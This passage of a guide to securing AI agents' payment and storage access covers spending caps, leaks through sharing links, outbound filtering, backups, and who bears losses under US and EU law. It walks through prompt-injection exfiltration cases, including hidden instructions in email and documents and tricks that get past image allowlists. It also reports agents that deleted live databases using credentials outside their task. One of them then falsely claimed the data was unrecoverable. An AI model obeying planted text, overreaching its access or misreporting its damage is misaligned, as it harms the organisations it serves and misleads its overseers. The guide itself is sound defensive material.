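Companies buying payment services should look for the same weakness in their suppliers. AP2 separates the shopping agent, the trusted approval screen and the credential provider, but allows a single company to play all three roles. The checks still exist then, but a bug or a break-in at that company could affect all of them.

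### Prepaid balances

A prepaid balance limits losses even if the spending rules fail. The company puts, say, €500 in a separate account or on a prepaid card and gives the agent access to no other money. Payments stop when the balance runs out, provided there is no overdraft or automatic top-up.

Automatic refills can undo most of the benefit. If the account adds €500 whenever it runs low, the attacker in the worked example can take the full €7,600. A daily refill is safer, but how much safer depends on the refill rule. Topping the balance up *to* €500 each morning limits the attacker to two payments a day and €1,900 over five days. Adding €500 each morning lets unspent money accumulate, so the attacker could take €2,470.

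Prepaid balances work especially well for x402 and other small online payments, where an agent stuck in a loop can spend money faster than anyone can react. They work less well for invoices, because one legitimate bill may exceed the balance. Refunds usually come from the balance that holds the shop's sales income, which may be large. The shop can move that income to its bank regularly, but it still needs a daily refund cap because new sales keep refilling the balance.

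## Storage connectors: preventing leaks and permanent loss

A spending cap limits a payment loss to a known sum, but nothing similar limits the damage from a leaked contract or a deleted database. Storage connectors link agents to shared drives, document libraries, databases and cloud storage. They can cause three kinds of harm: data can leave the organisation, it can change without anyone noticing, or the agent can delete it. A control that works against one may do nothing about another, as with backups, which can restore a deleted file but can't undo a leak.

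| Harm | Example from the online shop | Can the shop undo it? | Controls that help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaves | A stranger gets the supplier price list | No | Folder and row limits, sensitivity labels, blocked outbound destinations, restricted sharing |
| Data changes unnoticed | The agent rounds every product weight while tidying a spreadsheet | Yes, if a clean version still exists when somebody notices | Read-only access, separate test data, version history |
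| Data disappears | The agent deletes the order database | Yes, if a copy survives | Separate test data, delayed deletion, backups the agent can't reach |

### Secrets and outsiders' text in the same drive

A shared drive by itself supplies two parts of the lethal trifecta, private data and untrusted content. PromptArmor lists financial models, customer data and board papers among the private material in a typical drive. The same drive may hold files that outsiders have shared, along with their comments and suggested edits. Document libraries have the same mixture if guests can upload to them. Even a database that outsiders can't open may contain untrusted text, because customers often write some of its contents, such as survey answers and complaint descriptions.

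An employee who opens a stranger's file usually knows where it came from. An agent that searches the drive for "delivery terms" may retrieve that file along with a confidential supplier contract and load both into the model's context. The employee sees only the answer and may never learn that the stranger's file contributed to it.

The shop could keep outsiders' files in an "incoming" folder that its main agent can't read, and have an employee move each file after checking it. The employee would need to check a plain-text copy, because an attacker can make instructions too small and pale to see on the page. Checking takes some time, and it doesn't help with files that outsiders can still edit after the move.

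### How a sharing link leaks a file

An agent can leak a file without reading or downloading it. PromptArmor's audit of common connectors includes one for document libraries that can create sharing links, invite people to a file and change its permissions. These tools leave the file where it is and change only who can open it. An outsider who has been given access can then open the file on the storage company's own website.

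When an agent shares a file by creating a link, the file's contents don't pass through the agent or the organisation's network, so software that searches outgoing traffic for confidential text can't detect the leak. The log records only a change of permissions, which can look like ordinary office work. The link may also keep working after the organisation cancels the agent's token, so an administrator has to find and remove any links the agent created. A link to a folder is worse than a link to a file because it can expose documents that employees add later.

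An attacker can't use a public link without its address, so the agent needs some way to send it to them. An invitation usually doesn't require this because the storage service emails the recipient.

The drive's settings are the most reliable way to stop an agent from sharing files outside the company. If an administrator blocks external sharing, or permits it only with named partners, the service will refuse a prohibited request regardless of what the model has read. A shop that often sends files to customers can leave sharing to its employees and give the agent an account that can't share. If a link is still shared wrongly, an expiry date limits the damage.

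### Two leaks through approved addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Outlook, Teams and other office software, could read an employee's email and any file the employee could open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use this access to steal data by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the flaw of the same name worked.

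The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's application then loaded the image automatically, sending the address and the data in it to the attacker.

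Microsoft had limited the sites from which Copilot's interface could load images. But the approved list included a Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request, so the data could reach an unapproved site through it.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything, and Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so the only known cases of data being taken were in the researchers' tests. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scored it as a flaw that an outsider could exploit without an account or any action by the victim.

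The second case, Zenity Labs' 2025 demonstration *AgentFlayer*, involves ChatGPT with a connector to Google Drive. A user uploads an outsider's document and asks for a summary. The document contains invisible instructions to search the user's Drive for API keys, which programs use as passwords. ChatGPT finds the keys and puts them into an image address, and loading the image sends them to the server at that address.

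OpenAI checked image addresses before loading them, which stopped the researchers' first attempt. They then moved the image to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, which the check accepted. Anyone can rent space there and log incoming requests, so the researchers could read the stolen keys in their own log. They took only keys they had put in the Drive for the test. Their account doesn't mention a later fix. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from the publicity.

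The agent in this demonstration did not need write access to the Drive, so a read-only connector would not have prevented the leak. The leaked data included API keys, which a thief can use to enter other systems. An organisation should remove passwords and keys from its shared drives before connecting an agent to those drives.

Similar flaws have kept appearing. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one from June 2026 that needed a single click. In August Microsoft patched another, called CoSnitch, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. In December *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more attack methods. Vendors have repaired individual flaws quickly, but an organisation should expect more and limit what each could expose.

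### Blocking outbound destinations

An outbound filter, which allows requests only to approved addresses, can stop data from leaving even after an attacker has taken control of the agent's actions. But a company's own filter applies only to traffic that crosses the company's network, and much of an agent's traffic doesn't cross it.

ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, illustrates this. ChatGPT's research agent could access a user's Gmail account and the web, and a planted email could make it visit a web address containing data from the inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the employee's computer could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

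| How the data leaves | Where the request starts | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| An image in the agent's answer | The employee's browser or app | The AI vendor, and the organisation if the traffic crosses its network |
| A web page the agent visits | Usually the AI vendor's servers | The vendor; the organisation may be able to turn browsing off |
| A request from an agent the organisation runs | The organisation's servers | The organisation |
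| A sharing link | The outsider's own browser | Whoever administers the drive |

An organisation that buys its agent from a vendor should therefore ask what the vendor blocks on its own servers and in its app. Turning off web search may not be enough. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that an attack on Rovo, an agent from the software company Atlassian, extracted support tickets and internal documents despite an organisation-wide control on web search. Data can leak even when the agent's internet access is cut off. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw, now closed, that let data pass between accounts through a shared internal service.

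EchoLeak and the Google Drive demonstration both got past lists of approved destinations. An address is safe to approve only if outsiders can't receive data there. A large cloud company's domain isn't safe, because its customers include attackers, so the organisation should approve only its own storage account. It should also exclude any service that will fetch a second address on request. For an assistant that answers questions about files, it's simpler to block all outside images, since employees would hardly miss them.

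Data loss prevention software checks outgoing traffic for confidential content. It can easily detect a card number but may miss a contract paragraph that the model has reworded. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends it as an extra layer of protection and says its effectiveness varies with the type and volume of data. It suits an organisation where such software already works well, but having it is a poor reason to give an agent more access.

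The organisation can test for leaks without using real secrets. An employee puts a made-up password in a test file, tries to get the agent to send it to a server the organisation owns, and checks that server's log. If the password appears there, the agent has at least one way to leak data.

### Limiting what the agent can read

Every leak described above could expose only what the agent could read. If a drive holds 10,000 files and the agent needs 200 of them, limiting it to those 200 means a leak can expose at most 2% of the files. This holds for any method of attack, including undiscovered ones.

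But 2% of the files may include a much larger share of the confidential ones. If 300 of the 10,000 files are confidential and 150 of those are in the agent's folder, the agent can still reach half of the confidential files. The organisation should count confidential files separately and, where possible, move them out of the folder. The limit also weakens as the folder grows. If employees add 20 files a week, the agent will have access to about 1,240 files after a year.

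The storage service must enforce the limit through the permissions on the agent's account, because planted text can override an instruction such as "use only the Deliveries folder". Account permissions also limit the damage from attacks that don't use the intended agent. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes a 2026 flaw in ChatGPT, since fixed, that let an attacker create an agent in an employee's name. The new agent inherited access to the cloud storage and other applications the employee had connected. An employee who had connected one folder would have lost far less than one who had connected a whole drive.

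In a database, the equivalent is to limit which rows and columns the agent can read. An agent answering a question about one order needs only that customer's row, and from that row the delivery address but not the date of birth. Some databases can enforce these limits themselves by checking every query against the identity of the person asking.

When a database can't, AWS recommends placing a "deterministic broker", ordinary software that follows fixed rules, between it and the agent. The shop's broker might offer a tool that takes an order number and returns the order's delivery status, with no way to request the full customer table. The broker can also limit how many orders the agent looks up in an hour, so an attacker can't collect the table one row at a time.

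Permission to change data needs to be limited separately from permission to read it. The NSA found that many MCP implementations don't distinguish between permissions to create, read, update and delete data. An organisation may therefore have to create a read-only account in the database and give the connector that account's credentials.

Sensitivity labels restrict access file by file. An employee or a program marks a file "confidential", and the storage service or the agent's software refuses to open it for the agent. This protects a salary list that somebody saved in the Deliveries folder by mistake, which a folder limit would miss. Labels fail if nobody labelled the file, or if an employee copied the salaries into a new document without a label. An organisation with many old, unlabelled files would do better to start with folder limits and treat unlabelled files as confidential.

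Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outsiders' text as content whose instructions the model should not follow. Marking helps, but it still depends on the model ignoring those instructions. They write that Microsoft's fixes reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Excluding the text is more dependable, but the answers then can't draw on useful messages from customers and suppliers.

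### Two deleted databases

The best-known deletions involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. Lemkin didn't know that the application used a single database for both testing and real data, which gave the agent direct access to the live database.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data.

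That was false. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, but SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed restoring it from backup. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost production data to an AI agent on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. The agent searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete any storage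 in the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway.

The agent used the token to delete a volume, or virtual disk, apparently assuming that only the test environment used it, but the volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving at those customers' counters to collect cars.

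Railway later recovered the database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and the provider confirmed this within a week. The lasting damage was therefore lost time and disrupted business rather than lost data.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes two of Crane's claims. Crane wrote, before the recovery, that the backups were gone and that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that narrower tokens already existed. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Each writer had a reason to blame the other side, but they agree on the facts that matter most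 here: one broad token was stored in a file, and one request deleted the volume immediately.

A person who deleted the volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the API, which programs use, deleted it at once. Agents usually use APIs too, so an organisation should test a service's safeguards through its API and not just check the warnings on its website.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose the projects an agent can reach. He goes too far in saying that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", since an agent can use an approved deletion tool on the wrong database. The short-lived tokens would still have helped, because the agent would have had no lasting credential to find.

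Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, and a list of failures can't show how often agents fail, but the cases suggest that these two companies weren't the only ones affected.

### Keeping test data separate

Replit now separates development data from live data. According to its documentation, the agent can edit a development database but can't modify the live one. It can look at live data through a read-only copy, which is enough to investigate most faults. A command like the one that erased Lemkin's records would now affect only the development data.

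Structural changes made to the development database can still reach the live one, because Replit applies them when the user publishes a new version. If the agent has removed a column, publishing can delete that column and all its data from the live database. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. This lets a person stop a deletion before data is lost, but people approve many things without reading them, so the live database still needs a backup.

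Separation also has to cover credentials. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment, but a token that reached both environments made the boundary useless. An organisation can check for this by signing in with every credential stored on the agent's machine and listing what each one can reach.

The test data should be invented, or stripped of names and other personal details. Using a full copy of the customer table would protect the live records from deletion, but a manipulated agent could still leak the same information.

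### Version history and unnoticed changes

People notice a missing database within minutes, but a wrong number in a spreadsheet can go undetected for months. If the shop's agent rounds every product weight to the nearest kilogram, the first sign may be an unexpectedly large bill from the courier. An attacker might also prefer a small change, such as a new account number on a supplier's record.

Version history keeps the earlier copy of a file each time someone saves it, so the shop can compare the weights before and after the agent's work. The history also needs to record which account made each change, which is another reason to give the agent its own account.

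The version history must go back further than the time it usually takes to notice a mistake. If a service keeps versions for 30 days and the courier's bill reveals the wrong weights after 45, every remaining version may contain them. Some services limit the number of versions instead. If the limit is 100, an agent stuck in a loop that saves once a second can push out the last good version in less than two minutes.

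The shop can shorten the delay by having ordinary software report each day how many files and rows the agent changed. If the agent edited 3,000 rows on a day when it was supposed to correct five, that would be easy to notice. For documents that rarely change, such as contracts, read-only access is better than any report. The agent can write its proposed wording in a separate file.

Version history can sometimes restore deleted files too, if it is stored elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, and Baude later recovered both through Dropbox.

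TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case in which a coding agent was supposed to delete a copy of some files, but the copy contained folders that pointed to the originals. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also deleted the stored history that the developer could have used to restore them, because that history was on the same computer. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it's less certain than the cases above, but the technical explanation is plausible.

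### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the service first hides the data and erases it only after a waiting period. During that time, an administrator can restore everything in a few clicks. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it also delays the deletion of backups. Replit users have seven days to recover a deleted live database, but they have to contact support to do it.

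The waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent has to outlast the times when nobody is watching. If an agent deletes a folder at 16:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before the office reopens. Seven days covers a weekend but not a two-week closure. A short delay is much more useful if the system alerts a person to every large deletion.

The agent must not have permission to empty the recycle bin or shorten the delay, because it could then make a deletion permanent. Delayed deletion may also not cover every way of losing data. Replit's seven-day delay applies to removing a whole database, while recovering deleted rows requires a backup or a restore to an earlier point in time. Overwriting a file with an empty one may not count as deletion, so version history is needed to recover the earlier contents.

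Keeping deleted data adds storage costs and may conflict with a legal duty to erase personal information on request. An organisation should choose a retention period it can explain, and permanently delete the data when that period ends.

### Backups the agent's token can't reach

A backup limits how much work an organisation loses when other safeguards fail. If a shop backs up its order database every night at 02:00 and an agent deletes the database at 16:00, the shop loses up to 14 hours of work. If the agent's token can also erase the backup, the shop can lose all its order data.

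| Backup arrangement | Newest copy left after a deletion at 16:00 | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every night at 02:00, separate credentials | 02:00 that day | Up to 14 hours |
| Every hour, separate credentials | 15:00 that day, or later | Up to 1 hour |
| Every night, and the agent's token can erase it | Perhaps none | Up to everything |
| Every hour, and the agent's token can erase it | Perhaps none | Up to everything |

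More frequent backups reduce the loss only if the agent can't reach them. Under the nightly plan, the shop would lose almost 24 hours of orders if a deletion happened at 01:59, just before the next backup. Some services can restore a database to a chosen moment, which reduces the loss to minutes. Replit offers this for live databases, along with daily backups.

The organisation should keep backups out of the agent's reach by storing them in a different account, with credentials that never appear on a machine the agent uses. Many storage services can also lock a backup so that nobody can alter or delete it for a set period, even if an administrator's password is stolen. The live system should be able to add copies to the backup account but not delete existing ones. A copy on the same disk may help after a bad edit, but it can easily be lost with the original, as PocketOS's experience shows.

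A single recent backup doesn't protect against errors that take time to discover. If the agent corrupts the product weights at 16:00 on Monday and the shop finds out at noon on Thursday, the backups from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday all contain the wrong weights. A shop that keeps only the last two nightly backups has no clean copy. Keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year would cover most errors that are discovered late.

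An administrator can easily test the separation by creating a worthless backup, signing in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete it. The deletion should fail. A second test is to restore a real backup into a spare database and count the records, since a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete. The shop should also time the restoration, because if it takes nine hours, staff will need a way to handle orders by hand for a day.

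After a deletion, the organisation should first stop the agent and cancel its credentials, so that it can't make things worse by attempting a repair. Nobody should rely on the agent to say whether the data is recoverable, because Lemkin's agent was wrong about that. PocketOS's backups looked lost when Railway could still recover the data, so the organisation should contact the storage provider before it rebuilds anything.

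It should then restore the backup into a separate copy where it can, and transfer only the missing records. Restoring over the live database can overwrite good entries made since the backup. Replit warns that after such a restore, customers need its support staff to recover the overwritten data.

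## Who bears the loss and which rules apply

A spending limit caps a loss but doesn't determine who bears it. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the best deal on running shoes under $150. The agent spends $140 on the user's credit card for a stiff trail pair that the user would never have chosen, and the user disputes the charge. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, describes a similar purchase and points out that staying within the budget doesn't prove that the agent followed the instructions.

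### Where the user can claim

1. **The merchant.** A return is usually the quickest remedy. The merchant sent exactly what the agent ordered, so it owes a refund only if its returns policy or local law provides one. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, which would settle this case for at most the cost of return postage. US federal law has no equivalent general right.
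2. **The card issuer.** The user can tell the bank that issued the card that the payment was unauthorised, or that the goods weren't delivered as agreed. The second claim is weak because the shoes match the order.
3. **The merchant again, through a chargeback.** If the issuer refunds the user, it can use the card network's rules to recover the money from the merchant's bank, which passes the loss to the merchant. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, the merchant can avoid this by producing enough evidence that the payment was properly authorised.
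4. **The agent's provider.** The user can argue that the product was defective or broke the provider's contract. At a symposium that the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) summarises, participants doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims like this, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses that prevent them from suing as a group.

The merchant could therefore lose $140 and the shoes over a mistake it had no part in. In the United States, though, the user is more likely to lose the card dispute, because they gave the agent permission to buy.

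### What US law treats as unauthorised

Two federal regulations cover most consumer payments. Regulation E applies to debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z applies to credit cards.

| Question | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| How much can the consumer lose to unauthorised payments? | Up to $50 after prompt notice of a lost or stolen card or credential, up to $500 after late notice, and possibly more if the consumer doesn't report a payment within 60 days of the statement | Up to $50, and nothing for payments after the consumer notifies the issuer |
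| Who must prove authorisation? | The bank | The card issuer |
| When does the protection not apply? | The consumer gave the card or credential to the person who made the payment | The person had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card |
| Can the consumer dispute wrong or missing goods? | Not under this regulation | Yes, if the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed |

The third row matters most for agents. If a consumer lends a friend a debit card to buy lunch and the friend also buys a television, Regulation E generally treats both payments as authorised. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, considers it unclear whether connecting an agent to an account counts as handing over a card. Software isn't a legal person, but the company that runs it is, so a bank could argue that the user gave the credential to that company.

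Both regulations also exclude payments from which the consumer benefits. (The association's paper wrongly states the reverse for debit payments.) The user in this example received a pair of shoes, so the bank could also argue that this exclusion applies.

A consumer who has given someone a debit card can end that person's authority by notifying the bank. Disconnecting an agent in its own app may not have the same legal effect, so a user who no longer trusts an agent should also notify the bank.

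Common law is no more helpful to the user. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions unexpectedly. Participants in the symposium debated whether that view still suits software that makes choices. If courts decided that the provider is the user's legal agent, the provider would owe the user loyalty and have to disclose any commission from shoe sellers.

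### A manipulated agent and a company agent

Suppose a prompt injection, text planted on a web page to manipulate the agent, makes it send $140 to a criminal. The user receives nothing, so the bank can't argue that the user benefited. The bank can still argue that the agent paid with a credential the user had given it. The user can reply that the criminal caused the payment and had no authority to do so. Regulation E's official commentary protects consumers when a thief obtains a card or credential by fraud, but here the thief only manipulates the software that holds the credential. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept.

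In a third case, a company's purchasing agent may spend up to $500 per order but orders $5,000 of stock from a regular supplier. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, so contracts and state commercial law govern most of this dispute. If the company had let the agent place orders for months, the supplier could reasonably believe that the agent had authority for this one too, and the company would probably have to pay. The company would have a much better defence if the supplier had received a mandate that stated the $500 limit.

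The company's bank is even less likely to bear the loss. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with variations, a bank can usually hold a business customer to a transfer that nobody at the business approved, provided the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Mondaq suggests that companies check how their crime and cyber insurance treats payments that an agent starts.

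| Case | Who probably bears the loss in the US | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a request for shoes | The user | A return, or extra protection from the card company |
| Planted text makes a consumer's agent pay a criminal | Unsettled between the user and the bank | A court or regulator deciding whether the agent's permission covers the payment |
| A company's agent exceeds its limit | The company | Proof that the supplier knew the limit |

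### Payment rules in Europe

As of late 2026, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs payments there, and the rules that will replace it don't apply yet. PSD2 requires strong authentication for most electronic payments that the payer starts. The payer must use two independent kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and approval for an online payment must be tied to a specific amount and payee.

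A user can easily meet this requirement by checking a €140 order at a named shop and approving it on a phone, but not by telling an agent to buy next week from whichever shop is cheapest, because the amount and the payee haven't been set yet. In some arrangements, the user authenticates once and a merchant starts the later charges. If that first approval gave no exact amount, the user can claim a refund within eight weeks for a charge higher than they could reasonably have expected. A €140 charge under a €150 limit would be unlikely to qualify.

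A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to €50 if somebody misused a lost or stolen card or credential, and the full amount if the customer was grossly negligent. The customer loses nothing if the bank failed to require strong authentication, unless the customer acted fraudulently. The directive does not settle whether giving an agent one's banking password is grossly negligent.

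PSD2 is more explicit than the US rules that a bank's record of a card or credential being used doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. This helps a victim of prompt injection, whose agent would have used a genuine credential.

The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU and is considering changes. In *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Payments Association expected the Treasury to respond on authentication and agent payments in the last quarter of 2026, and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, to publish policy statements in 2027 and 2028.

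### When a storage connector leaks personal data

Payment law can restore a customer's money, but data protection law mostly requires organisations to protect information and respond properly when that protection fails. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of these duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If the online shop's agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the shop is the controller, and the agent's vendor will often be a processor, a company that handles the data on the shop's behalf.

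The shop would have to take these steps:

1. Record what happened, what effects it had and what the shop did about it.
2. Notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
3. Tell the affected customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

If the vendor discovers the leak first, it must notify the shop without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority from 72 to 96 hours and requiring that notice only for high-risk breaches, so an organisation should check the current deadline before writing its procedure.

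A leaked supplier price list triggers none of these duties if it contains no personal data, even though it might hurt the shop more than a leaked customer list. The GDPR's definition of a breach also includes accidental loss and alteration of personal data, so an agent that deletes customers' medical bookings can create a duty to notify even if no outsider saw them.

The 72 hours start when the shop is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. If nobody notices an agent's public sharing link for three months, the shop may still notify on time. It would then have to explain why its security measures did not detect the link, and the authority can fine it if those measures were inadequate.

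Customers can claim compensation from the shop, or from the vendor if the vendor broke its own duties. The two companies can agree by contract how to split the cost, but the contract can't remove the customers' rights. The United States has no general federal equivalent. Every state has its own law on notifying people of data breaches, and sectors such as healthcare have further rules.

### What supervisors expect

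The laws above don't mention AI agents, and financial supervisors have written few rules specific to them. The Consumer Bankers Association reported in January 2026 that US federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no guidance on agents in consumer payments and had shown no intention of doing so soon. Regulators can still use general bans on unfair and deceptive practices, which an agent could break by claiming to work for the consumer while secretly favouring a merchant in return for payment.

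The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that by October, officials privately thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous software and who is liable for its errors. In Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), Bank of England staff ask whether a central body should set rules for agents' identity. They add that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on payment systems giving the same result for the same input. Neither the officials' private view nor the staff blog post is policy that banks have to follow.

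In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to manage risks from their technology suppliers and report major incidents. A company that sells an agent to a bank should therefore expect the bank to demand audit rights and prompt notice of failures.

An unfinished US rule could determine how agents access bank accounts. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data with companies that customers choose. A court blocked enforcement, and National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. The rule doesn't cover who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

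| Kind of rule | Examples | Effect on a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Regulations E and Z, PSD2, the GDPR | Sets minimum rights and duties, though its application to agents may be unclear |
| Official guidance | The six cyber agencies' advice, Singapore's framework for agentic AI | May influence what counts as careful conduct, but gives nobody a right to a refund |
| Contract terms | Card network rules, bank agreements, agent providers' terms | Binds those who agreed to it, within the limits of the law |
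| Voluntary principles | The six banks' proposals of September 2026 | None until a law or contract adopts them |

### Who the contracts charge

While the law remains unclear, banks are changing their terms. Wells Fargo's terms, effective from 24 November 2026, describe the use of an AI agent as "at your own risk" and treat every transaction it starts as authorised by the customer. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms, effective from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does.

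These terms may have less legal force than they appear to. US law doesn't allow a consumer to waive the protections behind Regulation E, so a bank can't make a criminal's transfer count as the customer's own just by writing that into its terms. But the terms would support the bank's argument that the customer gave the agent authority. A customer with a small loss may also read them and never make a claim.

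Other institutions, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and Charles Schwab, refuse to let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, though customers can still share some account data, according to National Law Review. The Paypers reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has settled who is liable for their payments. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* adds that the bank is writing the liability rules with agent developers.

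Security is a valid reason for the restrictions, since an agent with the customer's password looks just like the customer to the bank. The banks also have money at stake, because an agent could move idle savings to accounts that pay more interest. Apollo's chief economist estimated that paying 3% on such balances would cost three large US banks $47 billion a year.

JPMorgan blocks agents from shopping with card numbers that customers have given them, but agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*. The major card networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments, which is more than US law requires, but that promise doesn't clearly cover an agent that chooses the wrong product. The Payments Association reports that American Express introduced the first network-wide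 protection for agents' purchases in April 2026. Users choosing a card for an agent should read the terms of any such protection closely, because it may cover mistakes that the law treats as authorised.

Agent providers also limit their liability. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous year. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, which would cover the shoes but not an emptied savings account. A business can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, and it should try to do so before connecting an agent to any system where losses could exceed the standard cap.

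### What the six banks propose

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), a detailed account in Greek, describes their five principles as voluntary, with no timetable for adopting them:

- **Transparency:** people should know when an agent is involved, whom it works for and how it decides, including whether sellers paid for a recommendation.
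- **Safety:** consumers control what they authorise, agents use payment details securely, and every party helps to resolve disputes.
- **Privacy and data:** each company gets only the data it needs, and any other use requires consent.
- **Choice:** nobody forces a particular wallet or payment method on consumers or merchants without good reason.
- **Interoperability:** different companies' systems work together.

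The proposal on losses matters most for the running-shoes dispute. The banks want liability to reflect where a risk or error enters the transaction. The agent's provider would pay if the agent ignored the word "running", and the merchant would pay if it had listed trail shoes as running shoes. A user who had asked only for "cheap shoes" would have little to complain about.

This is fairer than leaving the loss with whoever has the weakest contract, but somebody has to find the error first, and a $140 purchase can't justify a long investigation. The simplest arrangement for consumers would be an immediate refund from the bank, which would then recover the money from the company at fault. The principles could support such a scheme, but no law requires it for an authorised purchase.

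The proposal would also benefit the banks. Card issuers usually refund customers first, so a rule that makes agent providers pay for agents' mistakes would reduce the issuers' losses. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that banks say current dispute processes leave out some of the relevant parties. That complaint is reasonable, since a chargeback runs between banks and merchants and has no obvious place for the company whose software chose the product.

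Merchants share some of the banks' interest because they fear chargebacks for errors they can't control. They also worry about losing direct contact with customers and about paying for heavy automated traffic from agents that buy nothing. Some merchants complain that the one-time virtual cards Stripe uses for agents' purchases count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that technology and payment firms have moved ahead without waiting for the banks. East & Partners' *Visa, Mastercard and Fiserv Among Founding Members of New Agentic Payments Alliance* (2026) describes an industry group of more than 25 organisations that plans to develop standards and lobby regulators. Such firms need common rules to win merchants' trust, but agent providers have little reason to volunteer to bear a larger share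 of losses.

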